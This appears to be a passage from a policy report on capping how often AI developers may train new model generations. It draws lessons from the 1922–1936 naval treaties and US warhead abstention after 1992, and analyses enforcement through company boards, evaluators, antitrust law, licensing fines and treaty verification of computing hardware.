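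Altman described the limits as a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). The statement includes no numbers or enforcer and doesn't commit OpenAI to a waiting period or any other new delay. Its only concrete step was to publish OpenAI's progress in perplexity, which the company considers commercially sensitive. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses some of the gains from reasoning. The figures also come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't check them, as 凤凰网 notes.

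Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". They use the September pause as their example and say that shared standards would keep more cautious companies from falling behind. They are describing the problem faced by a player in the two-developer game who can't see the other's move. But OpenAI could also use the statement to explain not pausing again.

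### Competition and other explanations

OpenAI's August and September pauses came after something had gone wrong. Engineers had particular faults to find, and the company could resume work once it had dealt with them. The pauses show that a leading developer can interrupt its most valuable work at short notice and survive. They are weaker evidence that it would keep to a redesign cap, which applies even when nothing has gone wrong and staff can see no reason to wait.

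Standing promises have a worse record. Anthropic did not fully keep its promise about level 4, and it withdrew its pledge to pause. OpenAI's framework has had an explicit exception for rivals' behaviour since 2025. The 14-day rule is the closest of these measures to a redesign cap because it applies to every new frontier model, whether or not there has been an incident. Häggström criticised the rule on 2 December, when it was two days old.

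Competition clearly explains some of this record. Anthropic gave it as a reason for dropping the pause pledge, and OpenAI gave it as a reason for wanting shared standards. Companies have an incentive to blame their rivals, because that sounds better than saying their investors want a new model, but the behaviour of these two also fits the explanation. Both took steps they could reverse within weeks, and within days of Anthropic making its commitment on evaluators, which does little to slow development, OpenAI promised to match it.

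Competition doesn't explain everything. The change to the level 4 promise may partly reflect what Anthropic learned about classifying risks, as Karnofsky's argument suggests. OpenAI's pauses followed security failures, and a shortage of computing power may have influenced the September discussions. Competition also doesn't explain why Anthropic delayed its next model when OpenAI had just matched its best score and Google was releasing a new model every week or two. Anthropic's stated concern for safety is a reasonable explanation, although having a new flagship on sale must have made the delay easier.

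Nine months before that delay, Anthropic had given up the pledge that might have required one. A written promise is therefore an unreliable guide to what a company will do, because the company may drop the promise or may delay without one. An owner choosing a supplier for a long-lived system should look at what the company has done when a delay was expensive, and put any limit the owner depends on into a contract.

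Anthropic has to decide in January 2027 whether its safeguards are good enough to start pre-training. Extending the delay after OpenAI or Google has taken a clear lead would be much better evidence for unilateral restraint than a six-week delay by a company at the top of the index. Outsiders will find the 14-day rule harder to judge unless Anthropic lets its evaluators see when each model finishes training and what researchers do with it in the following two weeks.

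## What earlier limits on new weapon designs show

The company limits of 2026 lasted days or weeks, but governments have kept limits on new weapon designs for much longer. In 1922, five naval powers agreed to stop building most new battleships, and they largely kept to this for almost 15 years. The United States has put no newly designed nuclear warhead into service since 1992, although it is now developing one. Unlike the naval powers, it held back without any matching promise from its rivals.

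### A ten-year halt to new battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning large and expensive fleets. In the Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922, they agreed with France and Italy to abandon their capital ship programmes. The treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), defines a capital ship as a warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that exceeds 10,000 tons or carries a gun with a calibre above 8 inches. New capital ships could not exceed 35,000 tons.

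The treaty combined a temporary halt with a minimum service life. For ten years from 12 November 1921, the day the conference opened, no navy could start a new capital ship. After that, a navy could normally replace a ship 20 years after its completion, and lay the replacement's keel after 17. But Britain could build two new battleships because it had none under construction (Naval Gazing, 2018), and France and Italy could start some replacements from 1927.

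Navies could rebuild their old ships only to protect them against aircraft and submarines, and could add no more than 3,000 tons to each, about 11% of the weight of the American battleship Nevada. With small exceptions, they could not thicken a ship's side armour or change its main guns. If a ship sank by accident, its navy could replace it immediately, but this brought forward a scheduled replacement rather than adding an extra one.

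The treaty provided for no inspectors or penalties. Each government had to tell the others when it authorised a replacement, when it laid the keel and how large the ship would be. It also had to disarm or disable the old ship within six months of completing the new one and scrap it within 18 months, so no government could keep old ships as a hidden reserve.

Japan accepted a limit of 315,000 tons of capital ships, 60% of the 525,000 tons allowed to Britain and the United States each. In return, both countries promised not to turn their Pacific islands into naval bases that could threaten Japan (National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*). Without that promise, Japan would have had much less reason to accept a smaller fleet.

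### Cruisers, small carriers and overweight ships

The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number. A cruiser could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns, and navies soon built many ships at those limits. Aircraft carriers under 10,000 tons did not count as carriers, and Japan began building one, the Ryujo, in 1929.

The London Naval Treaty closed both gaps in 1930. According to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, carriers of any size now counted toward the limits, and the United States, Britain and Japan could have no more than 18, 15 and 12 heavy cruisers respectively. Those cruisers could total 435,200 tons, more than twelve battleships of the largest permitted size. France and Italy did not accept the cruiser limits.

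The same treaty extended the halt on new capital ships to the end of 1936, although France and Italy could still build some of the replacements already allowed. Britain, the United States and Japan also agreed to dispose of nine older ships, but could keep three of them for training after removing some of their guns, armour and boilers. Japan kept the Hiei this way and by 1940 had turned it back into a fully armed battleship, which it could not have done if it had scrapped the ship.

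Some navies also built ships heavier than they admitted. Italy's Zara-class cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by more than 1,000 tons. Its battleship Littorio, begun in 1934, weighed over 40,000 tons when the limit was 35,000. Other governments could count ships and estimate their length but could not weigh them.

### Japan's withdrawal and the escalator clauses

Japan came to resent its smaller allowance and asked for equality. When the other members refused, it gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. Any member could end the treaty for all by giving two years' notice, so the limits expired on 31 December 1936. Japan's navy minister welcomed the end of what he considered an unjust restriction, according to *Naval Freedom*, a January 1937 newspaper report on Papers Past.

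The 1930 treaty's escalator clause let a member build more if a non-member's shipbuilding threatened its security. The other members could then increase the same category of ship in proportion. In July 1936, Britain used the clause because Germany was rearming, as Time magazine reported. It kept old destroyers it would otherwise have scrapped, which entitled Japan to keep extra destroyers too. Japan wanted to use part of this allowance for submarines. When the United States objected, Japan used the clause itself to keep 15,000 tons of old submarines. Within six months, an exception Britain had used in response to Germany had spread to another country and another kind of ship.

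Britain, France and the United States signed a weaker treaty in March 1936. NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* shows that the new treaty kept the 35,000-ton limit on each battleship but no longer restricted how many battleships a navy could build. Members had to give four months' notice before laying a keel. Battleship guns could be no larger than 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if any of the five Washington powers failed to accept it by April 1937.

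Britain urged Japan to accept 14-inch guns. According to a 1937 telegram published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, it also urged Japan to do nothing that would make others use the new escalator clause and bring "the whole Treaty system to the ground". Japan did not agree. The United States then gave its new battleships 16-inch guns, although it had designed their armour to resist 14-inch shells. Britain kept the 14-inch guns it had already ordered for its next ships, so it ended up with the smaller weapon because it had planned early around a limit that others might reject.

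Early in 1938, the three treaty powers heard that Japan was building 46,000-ton battleships and asked whether this was true (Time). Japan refused to say, arguing that exchanging information would not help without a fair limit on numbers (quoted in an ibiblio chronology). Japanese naval circles also said that a weaker navy needed secrecy (Papers Past, *Navy Strength*).

The treaty powers could not confirm that Japan was exceeding the 35,000-ton limit. France told its partners that it had been unable to establish this "with certainty" and warned them of the consequences if they were the first to abandon the limit (Office of the Historian). Britain and the United States used the escalator clause anyway. On 30 June, the three countries raised the limit to 45,000 tons, the First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament (Hansard (1938)). The suspicion was justified, but the reported figure was far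 too low. The Yamato, which Japan had started in November 1937, weighed more than 60,000 tons. Japan was no longer party to a treaty limiting its ships, so the Yamato did not violate one.

The halt on new battleships held until it expired, apart from the ships the treaties allowed. Britain laid the keels of two battleships on 1 January 1937, and the United States and Japan started theirs later that year. The rule was easy to follow because battleships were expensive and every member's fleet was ageing at the same time. But designers had kept working during the halt, so construction could start as soon as it ended. A cap on AI redesigns could create a similar overhang of designs waiting to be built.

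### American warheads after 1992

During the Cold War, the United States regularly introduced new bombers and missiles and usually designed a new warhead for each, so it replaced most warheads before they wore out. After it stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992, warheads that engineers had expected to last at most 20 years stayed in service indefinitely, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reliable Replacement Warhead Program*, a 2009 report for Congress.

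Engineers kept existing warheads working through life extension. They took warheads apart, looked for deterioration and replaced worn parts with copies as close to the originals as possible. Under a redesign cap, this work would count as updates, not a new generation. Keeping the same designs for many years also gave engineers time to find and correct mistakes, much as programmers gradually remove flaws from old software.

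People had argued for decades about whether this could work. In 1978, three weapons scientists told President Carter that factories could keep making the same parts if they tried hard enough. For instance, if safety rules banned a hazardous material, the few workers who needed it could wear protective suits. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the two laboratories that design American warheads, replied in a 1987 report that exact copies were impossible because suppliers closed, batches of material varied and nobody had ever written down every detail that might matter.

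The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons programme, made a similar argument for a new design in the 2000s. It worried that many small changes would gradually make the warheads different from the versions that had passed explosive tests. Cold War designers had also left little room for error, because they wanted the most powerful warhead that would fit on a missile. The NNSA proposed a Reliable Replacement Warhead that would be easier to make and less sensitive to small defects, and expected to approve it without a test explosion.

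Critics thought the new warhead was more likely than the old ones to need a test, because nobody had ever exploded a warhead of that design. They also pointed out that no military mission required the new warhead. A 2006 study strengthened their case by finding that the plutonium cores of most warheads would last at least a century. The NNSA had previously estimated at least 45 to 60 years.

Congress had first funded the project in 2005, with $9 million that nobody had requested. By 2008, the NNSA wanted $88.8 million for it, and Congress provided none. The Obama administration cancelled the project the following year.

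### What the 2009 review found

The NNSA asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, to study how accumulated changes affected the old warheads. JASON's *Lifetime Extension Program (LEP)* (2009) found no evidence that the changes had made it riskier to certify the weapons. It concluded that existing methods could extend the warheads' lives "for decades, with no anticipated loss in confidence".

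This finding is encouraging for keeping a system going with updates, but it had important conditions. Engineers could still compare the weapons with data from the old underground tests, a fixed baseline of the kind a redesign cap would need. JASON warned that the programme for inspecting warheads was becoming inadequate and that specialists might leave if their work seemed unimportant. It also found that some safety and security features would require reused or newly designed nuclear parts.

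Sandia National Laboratories, which is responsible for many of the non-nuclear parts, disagreed with applying the main finding to those parts or to the whole warhead. It said that ageing and design changes could affect confidence in them. The disagreement is partly about what the study covered, but it matters because a warhead needs working electronics as well as a sound plutonium core.

In 2010, the Obama administration promised not to develop new nuclear warheads. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist, argued in Arms Control Wonk's *Grading the NPR* (2010) that the promise depended heavily on the meaning of "new". The policy allowed engineers to refurbish old warheads, reuse nuclear parts from other types of warhead or, as a last resort, replace nuclear parts with new ones. Government specialists could not agree whether the cancelled replacement warhead would have counted as reuse or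 replacement. The SALT II negotiators had also found that a limit on new designs left room to argue about what counted as new.

### The W93 and other new designs

Congress let the NNSA begin work on the W93, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles, in fiscal year 2021 (NNSA, 2023). Officials told Congress in 2024 that they would build it without test explosions, according to The Washington Times (2024). The feasibility study ended in March 2025, and by September 2026 the W93 had reached the engineering and manufacturing stage. The W93 and its reentry body are the first such American programme begun in nearly four decades, according to a Navy statement in Seapower, *Navy W93 Mk7 Program Enters New Phase of Development* (2026).

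Other designs may follow. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production*, reports that the NNSA requested $1.1 billion for the W93 in fiscal 2027, up from $807 million, and that its budget contained hints of three more new weapons. In November 2026, a Senate committee's funding document mentioned a bomb called the B94 for the first time. Trevithick (2026), in *Mysterious New B94 Nuclear Bomb Designation Emerges, First In Decades*, thinks it is probably meant to destroy deeply buried bunkers, but nobody has confirmed this.

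The United States therefore did not start the W93 until about 28 years after its last test, and the old warheads will remain in service for some time. The abstention came from yearly funding decisions by Congress and the president rather than a single binding rule, and either could have revived new designs earlier.

### Why the United States held back for so long

Cost is part of the explanation, although keeping old warheads was also expensive. The NNSA requested $1 billion for fiscal 2027 to extend the life of one type, the W80. The GAO, Congress's audit agency, found in 2024 that only 5 of 42 technologies in that programme had met the agency's readiness standard when development began. A new design could be even more expensive, because the country first had to restore its ability to make plutonium cores in quantity. The budget request for that work was $4.9 billion. The government could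 put off much of this expense while the old cores lasted.

The end of nuclear testing made it riskier to adopt a new warhead design. Leaders who approved one might have ended up with a warhead they didn't trust, or under pressure to resume tests. But the NNSA also used the lack of testing to argue for the replacement warhead, because it thought old designs would become harder to trust too. The W93 is going ahead without tests, so the moratorium can delay a new design without ruling it out. The moratorium probably mattered most while engineers were still learning how much they could establish from computer models and laboratory experiments.

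The effect of rivals' weapons seems more important. In 2009, supporters of modernisation claimed that every nuclear power except the United States was updating its arsenal. According to Harvey, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, 41 senators then demanded a modernisation programme, including money for a modern warhead, before they would accept further cuts under a treaty with Russia. But old American warheads could still destroy their targets after Russia built new ones, and the American arsenal served its main purpose as long as enough of it could survive an attack and strike back. In the formula r × T for the gap between a capped system and its rivals, r was close to zero.

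Recent programmes fit this explanation. Supporters of the proposed bunker-buster no longer think an old design is good enough, because existing bombs may not reach its intended targets. The Navy's argument for the W93 is less specific and refers to flexibility and future needs. The abstention probably lasted mainly because old designs stayed good enough, though the halt in testing also made each new design less attractive. Cost matters less because both choices were expensive.

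There was also less pressure to end the abstention because it still allowed the military to make its bombs more accurate and more powerful. The Air Force received the B61-12, an old type of bomb with a new guidance system, and then a version with a more powerful explosion. Neither needed a completely new nuclear design.

### Lessons for a redesign cap

| Question | Battleships, 1922–1936 | American warheads after 1992 |
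|---|---|---|
| Who enforced the limit? | Rival governments, which could respond by building more | Congress and the president, mainly through yearly budgets |
| What could others see? | Keels, ships and their approximate size, but not their true weight | Budgets and any large test explosion, but few design details |
| How did people use the exceptions? | Navies built more cruisers, and later used escalator clauses to keep old ships and raise the size limit | Engineers replaced parts, reused tested designs and improved guidance |
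| What ended it? | Japan rejected its smaller share and gave notice | The government wanted new options and a working design industry, and Congress funded the W93 |

The naval treaties suggest that an owner under a cap will put its effort into whatever the cap leaves out. If an AI law limited only the largest models, developers might build groups of smaller ones, as navies built cruisers. Lawmakers could then widen the law, but the naval powers took eight years to extend their limits to cruisers, and an AI developer could release dozens of models in that time. A cap should therefore let an enforcer close gaps without waiting for a new treaty or law.

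An escalator clause can help preserve a cap by letting members raise it by a limited amount in response to an outsider. The 1938 agreement kept some limit on battleships when Britain and the United States might otherwise have dropped it. But it raised the limit in response to a secret Japanese programme that nobody could measure, and neither the old limit nor the new one restrained Japan. An AI agreement could treat such increases as strictly as security patches, requiring agreed evidence, a fixed limit and an expiry date.

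The warhead case shows that an owner also has to preserve the ability to redesign, because the original designers may have left before a successor is due. A ministry's engineers could practise on small test systems that never enter service. This would cost money and somewhat tempt the ministry to use the new designs, but the first redesign after a long gap would be more dangerous if nobody involved had done one before.

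### Where the comparison with AI fails

A battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign agents could watch. Britain started the King George V in January 1937 and needed almost four years to finish it, so the four months' notice required by the 1936 treaty came long before the ship could fight. At the pace of OpenAI's GPT-5 releases, two new versions could come out in four months. Rivals would need much earlier notice of a forbidden AI system, which would also be harder to detect than a battleship under construction.

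A country that stole the plans of a battleship still needed steel, guns and several years of work to build it. Someone who steals the parameters of an AI system can run it almost immediately, given enough computers, and make as many copies as those computers can handle. The naval treaties limited tonnage because each additional ship added to the expense. Limiting the number of AI systems would mean little unless the agreement also limited how many copies each owner could run.

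The most serious difference is that a battleship could not help design the next one. If Japan had secretly built one large ship, that ship would not have helped its engineers build a second one faster, but an AI developer that breaks a cap may use the new model to build its successor. Suppose the first forbidden model takes a year, and each model cuts the time needed for the next by 20%. The developer could then finish seven models in four years, rather than four models. The naval powers had time to discuss a suspected violation for three months before they changed their limit. Near the end of those four years, three months would be enough for the AI developer to finish another model.

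Warheads are also a poor guide to the pressure an AI owner would face to redesign. They sit in storage or on missiles, and their owners hope never to use them. Those owners don't lose customers to rivals with newer designs, and attackers can't send a warhead thousands of questions to find out how it fails. The warhead case is most relevant to an AI system whose job stays the same and whose owner doesn't need to outperform anyone. A water authority might be in that position, but a company selling its model to the public almost certainly isn't.

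These cases give some evidence about whether governments can keep to a limit on new designs, but they don't show whether such a limit would keep an AI system's values unchanged. The navies wanted to save money and prevent an arms race, and the United States wanted to keep its weapons working without testing them. A new battleship might be badly designed, but it had no goals of its own to pursue.

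## Enforcing a cap inside one country

Congress helped keep new American warheads on hold by refusing to pay for them. Nobody has this kind of control over private AI developers, because they raise their own money and can start a training run without asking anyone. Whoever enforces a redesign cap on such a company has to detect forbidden redesigns and be able and willing to impose a penalty large enough to matter.

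A ministry can enforce a cap on its own grid system by writing the cap into its contract with the supplier and refusing to pay for an early replacement. Enforcement is harder against a developer that sells its models and profits from replacing them.

### What private enforcers could see and do

A company's directors can find out about any training run, including those unknown to outsiders, and can dismiss the chief executive. But the directors of a listed company must consider its shareholders, who may want the next model quickly. Dismissal is also hard to carry through. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 in a dispute unrelated to a redesign cap, and he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

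A cap in the company's charter would be harder to drop than one in an ordinary policy, especially if changing it needed the consent of people with no stake in the profits. It would also need to be precise. OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most valuable work. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that the charter defines neither such a project nor "close". Once directors had agreed on what counts as a redesign, they could more easily tell whether the company had broken a rule of one redesign every two years.

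Embedded evaluators see more than any other outsiders, although Anthropic and OpenAI have not given them everything an employee can see. To check a cap, they would need only the start date of each training run, the computing power it used and logs of which models helped. A company could share these without revealing most of its methods. But evaluators who find a breach can only report it, and a company that invited them can ask them to leave. According to Diario TI, Amodei wants the law to make every frontier company accept evaluators, in a system similar to bank supervision. The evaluators could then report to a regulator with the power to act.

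Insurers could raise premiums for a developer that exceeds the cap, or refuse to cover it. Their interest depends on who is legally responsible for harm, because they care about losses they might have to pay for. Amodei, quoted by Zvi, wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI regulation. But many insurance policies last only a year, while value drift might take decades to cause harm. An insurer worried about a cyberattack during the policy's term might even want the owner to replace an old system early.

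Cloud providers know how much computing power each customer uses and could cut it off quickly. But they would lose a large customer, and they can't easily tell from usage alone whether the customer is training a successor or serving the public. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop AI models, so they would be policing their own competitors. A developer with its own data centres could ignore them.

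An industry standards body, which Demis Hassabis has proposed for frontier AI, could define what counts as a redesign and certify companies that kept to the limit. The industry already has the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Industry bodies rely mainly on what their members disclose, and their strongest penalty is usually expulsion. That would hurt a developer only if customers cared about certification, for example if governments bought AI systems only from certified companies. A body funded by its members may also hesitate to expel a large one.

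### Why an agreement among developers may be illegal

Developers could instead agree among themselves to keep a cap. They would have a strong reason to report a breach, since each could lose customers to a rival that redesigned early. But American antitrust law, which protects competition, may forbid such an agreement. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a coordinated pause is the kind of safety cooperation most likely to cause this problem.

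Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A company that decides alone to redesign every two years has made no agreement. Courts have also refused to find an agreement when rivals merely watch and copy each other. The law becomes a problem once developers promise each other to wait between redesigns.

A court would then choose between two tests. Under the "rule of reason", it weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harm. Under the "per se" rule, it condemns the agreement without considering the justification. Courts usually apply the per se rule when competitors fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. A promise to delay new models could count as restricting output, because customers would get fewer products. The staircase proposal's timetable of minimum gaps between releases would be an obvious target for such a claim.

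Designing a cap carefully may make the legal problem worse. Developers need firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties to trust one another, but Felstead notes that these features also help prove that an agreement exists.

Safety may not be an adequate defence, even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Developers who argued that competition makes AI dangerous would be making a similar claim.

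They do have some arguments. Courts have sometimes declined to apply the per se rule to unfamiliar arrangements, or to industries that need some cooperation to have a product, such as sports leagues, which have to agree on the rules of the game. Felstead also thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product.

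Few company lawyers would want to test these arguments. A developer that lost could owe three times the damages, and the Justice Department can bring criminal antitrust cases. Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could sue even if federal officials chose not to. The prospect of years in court may deter developers from an agreement that judges would eventually allow.

### Exemptions and official guidance

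Congress has already relaxed the antitrust rules for joint research. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, courts judge qualifying research ventures by the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government can limit their liability to actual rather than triple damages. But the act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of products, so Felstead thinks it may not cover a pause in development. He suggests an exception for pauses that respond to specific safety problems through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.

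That exception would help a developer that had just found a dangerous capability. It fits a redesign cap badly, because a cap applies even when nobody has found anything wrong with the next model, and supporters of the cap may want it to last for decades. Congress would have to accept that the number of handovers is itself a risk and write an exemption for limiting them.

Other exemptions cover less. A 2015 law lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for risks from frontier models. As drafted, it would protect developers that warn each other about a dangerous model or help each other deal with it. It doesn't mention agreements to stop work.

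Regulators could act faster than Congress. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and by June 2026 they had opened a public inquiry into the subject. The old guidelines generally presumed a collaboration lawful if its members held at most 20% of the market, or if at least three other independent research efforts could replace theirs. The leading AI developers would probably fail both tests, so new guidelines would need a separate rule for safety. Developers can also ask the Justice Department how it would respond to a particular plan. Neither kind of guidance prevents private lawsuits, and the next administration can reverse either one.

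A law that imposed the cap would solve the problem most completely, because companies that delay their models to comply with it are not conspiring with one another.

### Four versions of coordinated pausing

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out a scheme that shows how the choice of enforcer affects the legal risk. Testers check each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, restricts access to similar models already in use, and publishes no related research. Other developers learn of the failure and take the same steps. Work resumes once investigators understand the problem and the model meets a safety threshold.

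The table combines the paper's four versions with Felstead's assessment of their antitrust risk.

| Version | Who checks compliance | Main penalty | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody formally, though staff may speak out | Public criticism | Low |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers | Payments set by the contract | High |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor with a contract with each developer | Liability for breaking the contract | Uncertain |
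| Legal requirement | A regulator | Fines | None for complying |

Alaga and Schuett find the mutual auditor especially promising because developers might accept it and its tests would be less biased than their own. They expect that separate contracts with a third party might avoid the antitrust problem, though they stress that they are not antitrust experts. Felstead is less confident, since one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. An independent auditor with objective tests would at least give the developers a better argument that courts should apply the rule of reason.

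None of the four versions limits how often developers redesign. A developer whose models kept passing could build a new one every month. The auditor could enforce a cap, however, by recording every training run and withholding permission for the next one until the interval had passed. That would be simpler than deciding when a model is too dangerous, a question the paper leaves for later research. The cap might be harder to defend in court, because it would delay models that had failed no test.

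### What a licensing authority could do

A government authority could require developers to obtain permission before each training run, inspect their computing records and punish those that trained without a licence. It would need the power to act before a model is released. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified testers would check models above a computing threshold for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block deployment of any model that posed an unacceptable risk.

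Like SB 53's transparency report, that rule would not limit unreleased generations. Amodei's November proposal comes closer to what a cap needs. Mynavi News reports that it would require a risk assessment whenever a company began training a frontier model or using one internally, and that authorities could block either activity. They could do so if the model was dangerous or lacked adequate safeguards, but Congress would have to add a provision for blocking a model simply because it came too soon after the last one.

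Fines alone might not be enough. If G is what a developer gains from an early redesign, F is the fine, and q is the chance that the authority detects and proves the breach, the fine deters only if

q × F > G

The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for providers of general-purpose models. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. If a cap on redesigns carried the same maximum fine and the authority caught half of all breaches, the company would profit on average from any early redesign worth more than $750 million. An order to stop using the new model would work better because it would remove most of the gain.

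Officials might not give such an order, because they would face complaints from the company, its customers and perhaps the armed forces, and the danger they were preventing would be hard to show.

### Law and proposals in December 2026

No law limits how often developers may redesign their models, so an enforcer would have to build on rules made for other purposes. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that mainly require frontier developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU goes further by requiring providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce their risks, and Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict,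 withdraw or recall a model.

In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed such initiatives but considered voluntary commitments insufficient.

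Altman and Brockman named no enforcer for their proposed limit on superintelligence. The limit would depend on standards that developers agree among themselves, and Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the proposal gives governments no specific role. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* quotes OpenAI admitting that interpreting the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". If developers made those judgments together to decide when each could proceed, they might violate antitrust law.

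Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

| Measure | Status | Effect on how often developers redesign |
|---|---|---|
| State disclosure laws | Passed | None, though reports could help an enforcer count new models |
| EU AI Act | In force | None directly, but regulators can act against risky models |
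| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | None |
| Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait | Proposed | Slows the use of each new model in building the next |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | Proposed | Could block an unsafe model, but not a safe one that comes early |
| Altman and Brockman's limit | Proposed | None below the limit |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Proposed | None below superintelligence |

Only the waiting period directly concerns the time between one model and its successor, and it still lets developers use older models to build new generations. Lawmakers who wanted a true cap could add a minimum interval between training runs to Amodei's licensing powers, since the same inspectors could check both.

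### Objections to a national cap

A cap could protect the companies that are already ahead. If every developer could redesign only once every two years, a newcomer well behind the leader couldn't catch up by redesigning more often, so it would need a much larger improvement each time. Lawmakers could exempt developers below the frontier, as Amodei would exempt smaller companies from his rules. That would give the newcomer a fair chance of catching up, but it would also give the leader a stronger reason to oppose the cap. An antitrust exemption carries a similar danger, and Felstead wants any exemption to be narrow so companies can't use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

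Companies may also gain influence over their regulators, who depend on them for technical knowledge. A government could also abuse the system by blocking a company it disliked. Amodei's June proposal addresses this by limiting the government's blocking power to the four listed risks and calling for protection against political favouritism. Counting redesigns leaves less room for either abuse than judging whether a model is safe, because an inspector can check dates and computing records against a fixed rule. Much of that advantage would disappear if officials could grant exceptions freely.

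Companies could also comply only on paper. Zvi argues that any developer could game the risk reports Amodei wants, and says Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for California's law and another for its own use. A cap would be somewhat harder to game if inspectors checked the computing records directly.

A later government could repeal the cap. Ten years include five congressional elections and at least two presidential ones, and pressure for repeal would probably peak towards the end of each interval, when the capped systems were most outdated. American politics can also change quickly before a law exists. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans but could move once Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. The White House could still oppose it, and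 *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

State laws could provide some protection against repeal of a federal cap if Congress let states go further than the federal minimum, as Amodei wants. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response to Senator Maria Cantwell's proposed framework for frontier AI, Londono (2026) argues instead for a single federal law that overrides state rules, because a patchwork would be costly and confusing. A single definition of a redesign would be easier to follow than fifty, but if Congress overrode the states and later repealed its own cap, no legal cap would remain.

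Lawmakers might also adopt a bad cap in a hurry. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, expect that serious harm from automated AI research would create pressure for badly designed or draconian rules, and cite a proposed ban on AI data centres as an example. They recommend that the government prepare now by getting better information about automated research and more capacity to respond, then restrict only the activities that pose severe risks. This seems sensible for a redesign cap too. A government could start by requiring developers to register every large training run, which would be useful even if it never set a limit.

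The remaining objection is that a domestic cap helps foreign rivals. InfoCom reports that Trump has cited the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules. Amodei would instead try to slow China by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off its remote access to data centres and protecting American models from theft. These measures could make a short limit easier to bear, but they would have to work for much longer to protect a country with a ten-year cap.

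A country with a large market could also ban the sale of any model whose developer has broken the cap, wherever the developer built it. This would give foreign companies that want those customers a reason to comply, but it would not give one to a foreign army that builds AI systems for its own use.

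## Enforcing a cap by treaty

A cap will bind a foreign army only if its government accepts one. No court can make a government keep such an agreement, so each country would need its own way to detect a breach and enough time to respond.

A government could break the agreement by starting a training run before the agreed interval had passed. It could also rebuild a system and report the work as an update. Or it could train a successor and use it in secret, for instance to plan military operations or to design the next model.

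### What inspectors can and cannot see

Most verification plans begin with computing hardware. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the computing needed to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, and large data centres are easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says they could start immediately, but only if governments let them in. Chips that prove their own location remotely would reduce the need for visits.

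A chip count shows how much training a country could do, but not what the chips are doing. Power monitoring has the same weakness, although electricity records and satellite images may reveal a large undeclared data centre.

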